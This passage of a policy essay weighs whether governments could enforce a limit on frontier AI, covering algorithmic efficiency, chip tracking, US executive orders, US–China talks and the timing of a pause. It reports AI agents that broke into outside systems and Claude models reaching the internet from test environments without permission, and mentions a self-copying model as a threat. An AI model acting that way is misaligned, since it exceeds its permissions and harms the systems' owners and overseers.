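Barnett's range of threefold to sixtyfold comes from studies that measured different things. The threefold figure is from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered pre-training between 2012 and 2023. The sixtyfold figure is from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025, which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes training after pre-training. Scher measured how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, not how quickly better methods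 advance the frontier. Followers can progress faster because they know the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs.

Scher grouped models by their score on a set of benchmarks and, for each score, tracked the smallest training run that had reached it. Some of these trends rest on very few models. One, based on six models released within seven months, implied a 30,000-fold improvement per year. The weighted average of the trends is 57-fold and the median is 16-fold. Scher's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

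A commenter objected that such a wide spread made the method unreliable, and suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, were driving the result. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44-fold and the median did not change, so the commenter withdrew that point. The commenter still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Scher offered to bet on the result. The commenter declined, but predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall roughly thirteenfold over the next year. Scher also considered that quite likely, so the two disagreed less than it had seemed.

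Another estimate uses the cost of running models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of achieving a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. After restricting the data to open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms. However, a government setting a training threshold needs to know how fast training efficiency is improving, and that rate may be different.

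Researchers also disagree about what causes the gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's published methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. But their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and some methods help mainly in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a design saves 10 per cent at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient.

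A small secret project would miss the gains that appear only in large runs. It would also have trouble training on a stronger model's outputs if the limit had kept anyone from building one. The fastest catch-up estimates therefore apply best to capabilities that somebody has already reached. If governments stopped frontier development before a dangerous capability appeared, secret projects would probably approach it more slowly than the catch-up estimates suggest.

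Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares the main estimates and finds error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess for all stages of training is tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Across that interval, the threshold in the worked example would fail in anywhere from 1.8 to 10 years, so a government could not safely plan around the middle of the range.

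### Chips, open models and scattered training

Most of the world's AI chips are in American data centres, but Barnett reports that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly through legal sales and smuggling. For enforcement, the amount of AI compute held outside the five largest owners matters more than its share of the world total. The five largest owners' share grew between early 2024 and the end of 2025, but the amount that everyone else owned still rose if the world total grew by more than about 28 per cent, as it almost certainly did.

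A brief lapse in enforcing a limit would become permanent if a developer published a dangerous model's weights, because anyone could download them. Barnett does not consider existing models catastrophically dangerous, so the releases so far have not ruled out a future limit. But if one company trained a dangerous model and another soon matched it and published the weights, governments might have only months to prevent the release. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute.

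Frontier companies and smaller groups also continue to publish methods for training one model across separate sites with less communication. If scattered clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring, could train a dangerous model together, governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters or monitor smaller ones. They could also ask internet providers to look for traffic that suggests such training. Barnett expects that skilled people might evade the internet checks. Each time governments lowered the size at which they monitor clusters, they would inspect more ordinary users.

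### AI that speeds up AI research

A research ban becomes harder to enforce as AI systems take over the research. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main finding that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

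METR's estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate is 1.4 times if it includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks that a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra reasons that capability depends on both chips and methods (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). If the supply of chips grows at its old rate, methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before for the overall pace to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and chips for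 experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have become four to nine times as productive, the square of the speedup in methods. Cotra raises the guess to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold boost.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposes a simpler explanation. OpenAI's progress doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were still too weak then to help much with research. Anthropic's progress doubled in late 2025, perhaps just because it benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. Tom Davidson accepts that AI is speeding up research, but argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow it down later. In that case, controlling large clusters would restrain automated researchers as well as human ones.

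OpenAI's pre-training results are another possible sign of faster progress. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the log-perplexity of the company's base models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by METR's Cotra and Denain (2026), fitted two straight lines to the results for models released since 2022, all tested on the same unpublished OpenAI code. The fitted lines show log-perplexity falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by about 2 per cent a year and is now falling by about 14 per cent.

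The cause of OpenAI's gains matters more for a limit than their speed. If the gains came from more compute, a FLOP threshold would still apply to the next such run, but if they came from better methods, the threshold is becoming less effective faster than the older estimates imply. The forum user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that both contributed, because OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied the accumulated research and spare compute all at once. On that account, much of the jump is a delayed gain that will not repeat.

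The jump might also be partly an artefact of measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test set was small and that, partway through the series, OpenAI changed how it splits text into units. Two broader measures of capability show no matching break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In a December 5 note, METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how much models gain from producing longer answers.

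A limit on perplexity would also become less effective over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's curve and pointed out that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier. If that held for the leading companies, a perplexity cap could at most halve the pace of progress. It might slow progress even less, since companies under a cap would put more effort into the later stages.

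### Whether the window is closing

Some of Barnett's trends threaten a limit less than others, and some conditions still favour governments. Chip production is still concentrated, and Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold. A way to make chips without today's huge factories is unlikely to emerge soon, because new manufacturing processes have usually taken decades to mature. A government that began late could therefore still count most of the next generation of chips, though it would have missed earlier ones.

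Public alarm may also be making a limit politically easier. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, perhaps using their own models to sway the public. Yet in June 2026 Anthropic supported having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, as MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports, and in July employees of several leading companies asked for similar means. Supporting an option commits a company to much less than accepting a pause, and Amodei still opposes a pause. Businesses and armies may also come to depend on AI, which would make restraint harder to defend, although job losses and misuse could lead voters to favour it. Political support for a limit could therefore grow while enforcement becomes harder, and a limit needs support and enforcement at the same time.

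Barnett's definition of a dangerous model is broad enough to include models that substantially help to build dangerous successors. If AI has already doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, some existing models may meet that definition, and Barnett's plan to leave existing models in use would then be too lenient. But a thief who stole the weights would probably gain far less from them than Anthropic does, because the thief would not have its researchers or chips. The definition does not specify how much help makes a model dangerous.

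Barnett concedes that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, can predict a model's abilities before it is trained, or can tell whether it could set off dangerous research by itself. Testing may not settle this soon, since METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Barnett recommends acting early because the direction of several trends is clear but the time left is not.

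Governments would also get more warning in some cases than in others. As methods improve, officials could see the compute needed for a dangerous model fall and tighten the rules in response, though this would cost more over time. But a dangerous model could also appear in a single training run, and its developer might recognise the danger only after making the first copies.

### Keeping the option open

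Barnett proposes steps that governments could take now without stopping AI development. Governments could search for existing stockpiles of chips, act against smuggling, and require that new chips work only if their location can be verified. They could also discourage direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power through the cloud instead. The chips would then stay in a few large data centres, but many people could still use them.

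To keep chipmaking concentrated, governments could allow exports of the necessary equipment only to countries likely to accept inspections later. They could also pay for research on monitoring that would still work if a hostile state tried to defeat it. They could require AI companies to report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and chip holdings, and they could protect whistleblowers. Inspectors might work permanently inside the companies, as they do at American nuclear plants. The United States and China could start by telling each other where their main data centres are and how capable their internal models have become.

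Barnett describes the downsides as relatively small, which is fair compared with those of a halt, but they would affect some people more than others. A university that could no longer buy its own chips would depend on a large cloud company. Export restrictions could hinder diplomacy. A country that cannot buy chipmaking equipment has a reason to develop its own, which would spread production. It may also be less willing to admit inspectors from the countries that refused to sell.

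These steps mostly preserve control over hardware and give governments better information. A larger gap is that none of them slows algorithmic progress or stops a company from training a dangerous model. Barnett rates both developments as almost impossible to reverse.

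## Why present policy is unstable, and when binding limits could come

Governments could begin Barnett's preparatory steps now, but they could also drop them within weeks. Policy that rests on neither a statute nor a settled coalition can quickly become stricter or looser. The United States is the clearest case. Since 2023, its national policy on frontier AI has consisted mostly of presidential orders, which a president can revoke with a signature, and voluntary promises by companies.

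### From the Action Plan to voluntary reviews

Within hours of returning to office in January 2025, President Trump repealed many of the previous administration's guardrails for AI. The AI Action Plan followed in July, based on the premise that winning the AI race is a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. In December 2025, Trump signed an order meant to stop states from regulating frontier AI. *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, 2026) notes that the order divided Republicans and that experts disputed its legality. Supporters had already failed to do this through Congress, and California and New York had their own laws on frontier AI.

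The administration opposed international rules too. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected global governance of AI at a summit in India in February 2026 (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

Two months later Anthropic disturbed this policy by announcing a single model, Claude Mythos, which seemed able to find security flaws in much of the world's software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it. The White House drafted an order on reviewing such models before release and planned a signing ceremony for May 21. Trump cancelled the ceremony because he disliked the text and did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Twelve days later he signed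 a version without a ceremony. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order*, reports that it was not immediately clear how much the two versions differed.

Under the June 2 order, developers may give the government up to 30 days before release to examine their most advanced models for national security risks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) leads the process of deciding which models qualify. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, also welcomed it but complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled".

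This support was broad partly because the order was voluntary. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, praised that feature but worried that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against a company it was fighting, such as Anthropic. A mandatory version of the review would probably have lost Londoño's support, and perhaps that of some companies.

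By early September the administration had a framework for these reviews but had not published it. Advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). A confidential review may still catch a dangerous model, but it can't reassure a foreign government, which can't know what American officials test for or what they do when a model fails.

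### The Hugging Face attack and the White House accord

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and Modal Labs without being asked to. This changed the argument, because until then officials could treat dangerous AI mainly as a tool that criminals or foreign states might use. Soon afterward, Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered outside systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a similar incident during testing.

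The incidents did little damage, but by September the heads of some AI companies were publicly discussing a slower pace. Amodei published the first pacing essay that month. Altman postponed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

Trump's answer was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it. The accord therefore covers today's frontier models, not only superintelligence in the stricter sense. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

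1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent the model from hacking into systems or gaining access in other unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
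4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The first layer responds to the summer's incidents, and the third partly resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators. But a bad audit is reported to the company's own board. The accord creates no regulator or penalty, and it sets no capability level at which a company must stop. A company could comply with all four layers while training more powerful models as fast as its chips allowed.

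The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Self-policing depends on executives acting on safety warnings from their own staff, but on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed such warnings months before the first break-ins.

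### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. The United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

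The public positions were further apart. On September 24 Trump said the subject would be a big topic but he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The talks went ahead even as Trump rejected guardrails in public (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

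By September 26 the U.S. and Chinese governments had both announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements were nearly the same, but the White House promised another exchange "by November" and said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China promised one "in November" and still called the technology AI, according to the statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

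More seriously, the White House fact sheet does not define an incident, so it is unclear whether Washington would have to report a break-in by an American company's AI agents at a Chinese company, or how soon. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, also quotes Kratsios's warning that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

The channel could still help a later agreement. If inspectors found ambiguous evidence of cheating, two governments that already exchange reports would know whom to ask for an explanation. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), analysts saw no major breakthrough at the summit but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

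Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that they had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi asked for coordination to prevent security risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

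The most definite result concerned weapons. Bessent said on November 20 that the leaders had agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. This restricts how AI is used but does not limit its capabilities. Reports of the summit describe the leaders' own conversation but no separate session of the dialogue, although an exchange was due by November. They also do not mention either leader asking the other to slow down.

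Washington's other policies were moving towards competition. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that Bessent thinks China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy because it wants to build its own. If China succeeds, inspectors enforcing a global limit will have to monitor more chip factories.

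These understandings depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), but Trump's term ends in January 2029. The trade truce expires sooner, on January 10, 2027, although BigGo Finance reports that the leaders agreed to maintain it. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) name the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and the changing balance of power in Washington as threats to the improvement in relations.

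### Voters, money and courts

Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections of November 2026. The result is weak evidence of what voters want done about AI. Early that year, Leicht predicted that broader politics would obscure any signal about AI, because AI did not yet decide elections.

When pollsters ask Americans to name the most important issues, few choose "advances in the capabilities of computers", the category closest to AI. Leicht thinks this understates public concern about AI, because people who worry about it may instead mention jobs, inequality, the environment or the power of technology companies. When pollsters ask about AI policy directly, voters clearly favour legislation. But a voter can want a law to protect children from chatbots without wanting governments to cap what AI can do, so support for legislation in general is weak evidence of support for a capability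 limit.

Some political funds oppose strict AI rules and others back candidates who favour regulation, though the two sides are not equally funded. The best-known fund opposing strict rules, Leading the Future, campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law on frontier AI and was running for Congress. Leicht thought the attacks had mainly given Bores free publicity, but still expected him to lose in a crowded field.

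The companies have far larger sums at stake. By the end of September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who had paid those prices would lose a great deal if a limit then took effect, so they will probably resist it harder each year.

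Lawsuits add to the uncertainty. States may lose their power to regulate frontier AI if courts uphold the December 2025 order, and state laws could multiply if courts strike it down. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one government measure against Anthropic, taken during the company's dispute with the Pentagon, was unconstitutional retaliation. In September, a federal appeals court upheld a similar measure taken under a different law. The dispute began over how the military could use Claude, so neither ruling decides whether the government may restrict training. But companies that expect officials to punish them for disagreeing have more reason to fear a licensing system, even if they favour slower development.

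Neither party has a settled position on AI. Among Republicans, Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida are sceptical of the technology industry, while Vice President JD Vance will have to defend the administration's record if he runs for president. Democrats are divided between a populist left hostile to AI and moderates such as California's governor, Gavin Newsom, whose supporters include technology donors. Coalitions for and against strict limits could therefore both form across party lines.

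### What would make a rule last

The instruments now in use are easy to undo, and even a treaty would not be entirely secure:

| Instrument | Who must obey | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Order on reviews before release | Nobody; companies volunteer | The president revokes it |
| White House accord | Nobody; companies have only promised | A company stops complying |
| US–China incident channel | Neither government, in any enforceable way | One side stops reporting |
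| State laws | Developers that the state can reach | The state repeals them, or Congress or the courts override them |
| Federal statute | Developers within US jurisdiction | Congress repeals it, or a court strikes it down |
| Treaty | The countries that join | A country withdraws |

The Paris climate agreement illustrates the last row. The United States joined in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and began to leave again in 2025, each time on a president's decision. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and presidents have often used agreements like Paris to avoid that vote. Without returning to the Senate, they have also left treaties it had approved, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

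A lasting limit would therefore need a domestic statute as well as an international agreement. The statute would still bind American companies if a new president lost interest, unless Congress repealed it, though a determined president could enforce it weakly.

Because policy is unstable, it could also move toward limits. A president can tighten reviews as quickly as abandon them, within the powers that Congress has already granted. Trump went from cancelling an order to signing one in less than two weeks. His opposition to limits in November 2026 is therefore not a reliable guide to American policy in 2028, and a government that favoured limits might not continue to do so.

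### Whether a crisis must come first

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report from the policy institute Chatham House, that rapid progress on global rules may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. They think better summits and clearer principles will not end the present deadlock, because the United States and China each want an advantage over the other, smaller powers fear losing access to the technology, and international institutions have no power of enforcement. Their argument is about AI governance in general, and a capability limit would be one of the harder rules to agree on.

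A crisis might change this by forcing leaders to decide quickly, weakening those who can normally block action, and making cooperation look like the solution. The crisis could be a financial collapse caused by AI, an autonomous weapon that provokes a deadly response, or a loss of control over an AI system.

The historical examples support part of the argument. Five months after the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Basel III rules, which make banks hold more capital. After the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, countries strengthened their cybersecurity agencies. But the response to COVID-19 was disjointed, so a crisis does not guarantee cooperation.

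None of these crises produced anything like a halt. Countries went on building reactors after Chernobyl, under better rules on safety and notification. Basel III is a closer precedent because it limits the risks a bank can take with a given amount of capital, but regulators were still implementing parts of it more than a decade later. If AI follows the same pattern, a crisis would be more likely to lead to incident reporting and safety standards than to a ceiling on capability.

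The events of 2026 fit that pattern on a small scale. Mythos frightened bankers and officials, which led to a voluntary review. The Hugging Face attack and later incidents led to a voluntary accord. Together with the wider alarm, they also led to an undefined channel for reporting incidents, but no federal statute followed.

Wilkinson and colleagues could fairly reply that these were warnings, not crises, since the damage was minor. But that makes the theory hard to test, because if AI causes a disaster and governments still do nothing binding, someone can always say the disaster was too small. Amodei's warning provides a usable threshold. If AI agents caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage across several countries and no binding rule followed within a year or two, that would be strong evidence against the crisis theory.

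A crisis could also push governments away from limits. An attack by a Chinese model might persuade Americans that both countries need limits, or that the United States must build stronger defences faster. Bessent's remarks in November supported the second conclusion. A late crisis would be more dangerous. A model that copies itself across the internet might convince every government to act, but Barnett thinks its release would be almost impossible to reverse.

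For this reason, Wilkinson and colleagues focus mainly on preparation. They recommend treaties drafted in advance, with agreed "red lines", and government safety institutes with legal authority to act in an emergency. They also want technical means to shut models down and private channels between governments and between experts. Some verification methods take years to prepare, which strengthens their case. If a crisis held leaders' attention for six months, leaders could use only what was already nearly ready.

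### Short windows in Congress

Leicht argues that the political calendar could give Congress an opportunity to legislate on AI even without a disaster. Politicians who want to campaign on a popular issue gain nothing by settling it first. Before the midterms, Democrats had little reason to compromise because they could expect a better deal in the next Congress. After the elections, both parties know more about where voters stand, and fewer lawmakers are content to have done nothing about AI. The opportunity lasts from January 2027, when the new Congress meets, until candidates start campaigning for the presidential primaries, usually late in the same year.

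So far this has held up fairly well. Leicht predicted deadlock in Congress and litigation over the December order until the midterms, and none of the bills on frontier AI became law. He also expected little else to happen in policy, which was less accurate because the president acted twice without Congress. The theory explains when Congress can pass a statute, but it explains little about orders and accords, which don't need a window.

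Even if a window for legislation produces a law, that law might not limit capabilities. Leicht expects any law to be a bundle of concessions, which might include overriding state laws, protecting children, addressing current harms and copying California's rules into federal law. He advises safety advocates to tie their proposals to problems that voters already care about, because negotiators will drop stand-alone rules on frontier AI, however clever. A capability limit has no obvious connection to child safety, but it fits better with fears about jobs, since slower progress would give workers and employers more time to adjust.

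The president is another obstacle. Leicht thought Trump would probably sign a compromise, because vetoing one would embarrass Vance. That may still be true of a modest law. But BigGo Finance reports that Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen he would not allow strong regulation to suppress AI. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both houses, so a strict limit would require either that Trump change his mind or that many more Republicans vote for it than have voted for any AI bill so far.

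### Steady public pressure

Campaigners often work on the simpler theory that enough petitions, protests and worried voters will eventually make a limit politically safe. The pressure has grown. In 2023 most of the demand came from outside the leading companies, but in 2026 their own employees and some of their chief executives were asking for the means to slow down. Trump may have felt this pressure when he brought the companies together in September.

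But a government can also respond to pressure without imposing a limit. In 2026, Trump signed a document in response to public worry but left the companies unrestricted. Such a response can reduce the pressure, because lawmakers can claim that somebody has already dealt with the problem. Pressure is also stronger in some countries than in others. American voters can vote against a senator who ignores them, but they cannot make China accept inspectors.

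Xi's position partly supports the theory. He called for shared rules and technical standards in July and repeated the case for international cooperation in September and November, so if Washington changed its mind, China would already have publicly backed shared rules. It is less clear what Xi would accept in practice. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot agree to verification that gives outsiders access to secret model weights and training processes. That would rule out some forms of inspection, but not counting chips or limiting the connections between them, because inspectors can do both without seeing the weights.

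The three theories are compatible. Public pressure influences which proposals are ready and which politicians support them, an electoral window gives Congress time to pass one, and a crisis might prompt the US and Chinese governments to act at the same time. The crisis matters most for a global limit, because both governments have to be willing in the same period.

### How likely a limit is, and how soon

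Suppose each of two governments would be willing to sign a binding limit in one year out of five, with each year independent of the last. If the governments are also independent of each other, both would be willing in one year out of twenty-five, and the chance of at least one such year in five is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18 per cent. If the same events always move both governments together, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

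If verification were ready in only half of the shared opportunities, the two figures would drop to about 10 and 41 per cent. These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured how often either government would be willing. They do show why a shock felt by both governments could achieve more than years of separate campaigning, and why neglecting verification could waste it.

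Published expectations concern different events, and none of them amounts to a prediction that governments will adopt a global limit:

| Source | Date | What it expects or proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Leicht | Early to late 2027 | The best chance for an American statute on AI |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | By about March 2028 | A rise in political attention to AI |
| AI Futures Project | 2029 | A US–China agreement, as a recommendation |

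One advantage of Plan A's date is that a new American president takes office in January 2029 and could negotiate without having to defend Trump's record. But the AI Futures Project itself expects superintelligence could arrive in 2030 if governments do not act, which would leave very little time to build the inspection system.

A binding global limit before the end of 2027 looks unlikely. Trump would have to reverse a position he restated in November, and both governments would have to define terms they have left open and accept inspections that neither has publicly offered. A national law on audits or incident reports is considerably more likely in that period, since the companies have already promised similar measures. The odds beyond 2028 depend much more on events, including how dangerous AI turns out to be and who governs the United States.

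### Signs that a limit is near

Friendly summits and voluntary pledges are weak signs that binding limits are coming, because they require leaders to give up almost nothing. A step that exposes a government to some risk or is hard to reverse would be better evidence.

Written definitions would be an early sign of movement toward binding limits. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they or their officials then set out in writing which incidents each side must report and within how many hours, the channel would begin to resemble the convention on reporting nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl. A written definition of "minimum guardrails" would be a stronger sign, particularly if it covered the training of models as well as their use.

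The two governments might next exchange lists of their largest data centres, or let a few foreign inspectors count the chips at one site as a trial. Spending is also easy to watch. Grants for secure verification devices have so far come to a few million dollars a year, and a government that expected to sign a treaty would need to spend far more, several years before signing.

In the United States, the clearest sign would be a law that let a regulator stop a training run and fined companies that disobeyed the order. The law would apply only to companies under US jurisdiction, but it would give other governments less reason to suspect that the United States was asking them to accept a restriction it would not impose on itself.

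## When a limit should begin

Even if the United States and China were both willing to sign a limit, they would still have to decide when it should start, and the earliest date is not necessarily the best. If the limit cannot last forever, one that starts now may end before the most dangerous models exist, but waiting means relying on somebody to recognise the danger in time.

### What a month of delay is worth

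The value of delay depends on what people do with the extra time. Amodei does not think AI development should have paused in 2023, because researchers could have learned little from the models of that time. He favours pacing now because he sees today's models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

This is a good argument about alignment research, but delay has other uses. Nobody needs an advanced model to design a register of chips or train inspectors. If governments had spent six months of 2023 on that work, some of the slower verification methods would be closer to ready now. But they could have done it without stopping anyone from training models.

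Danger may also be concentrated near the end. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes an 18-month scenario in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three, because better models speed up the research. Gan assumes that three quarters of the total danger falls in those last three months. If that is roughly right, an extra month of safety work just before them would be very valuable. A pause that started two years before the 18 months began would probably be over before they started, since in Gan's main example the agreement stops being sustainable after 18.9 months.

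The best argument for starting sooner is that safety research takes time to accumulate. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, imagines a regulator who promises to keep the chance of catastrophe below about 1 per cent a month and to finish no more than a year behind the full-speed schedule. Without safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times that ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. That would take about 17 months even if a company devoted all its compute to safety. The whole schedule is only 30 months long, so a company that left the work until near the end could not meet both conditions.

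Gan proposes doing the safety research first and developing the models afterwards. If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. But the plan works less well if early research is less informative or goes out of date. Amodei had the same doubt about studying the models of 2023, and nobody has measured how much of what researchers learn from one generation of models still holds for the next.

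### Why governments need a head start

Governments also have to prepare for risks before they know exactly what those risks will be. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) relates this to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, but it did not know how the danger would appear or how best to test for it. It concluded that detailed rules could miss the main risks, so it supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures.

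By June 2026, Amodei wanted binding tests that could block a model's release, and worried that policymakers' early steps were at least a year behind the technology. By this account, the evidence became convincing only when the response was already late.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) adds that governments need years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers. Officials also tend to underestimate exponential growth. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25 per cent a year.

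Winter and Bullock oppose strict early rules, partly because such rules go out of date quickly. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Within months, DeepSeek released R1, built on a model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The bill would not have covered R1, and changing the threshold would have required another bill. It is therefore more useful to set up institutions early than to set detailed thresholds early.

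### Bostrom's timing model

Even if waiting makes AI safer, people will die in the meantime of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how long the wait should be, counting only the interests of people alive today. He favours fairly short delays, which surprised many readers because he is a philosopher best known for warning about human extinction.

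The simplest version is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that a successful launch would reduce everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* must be below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, *x* would have to be below 33 per cent.

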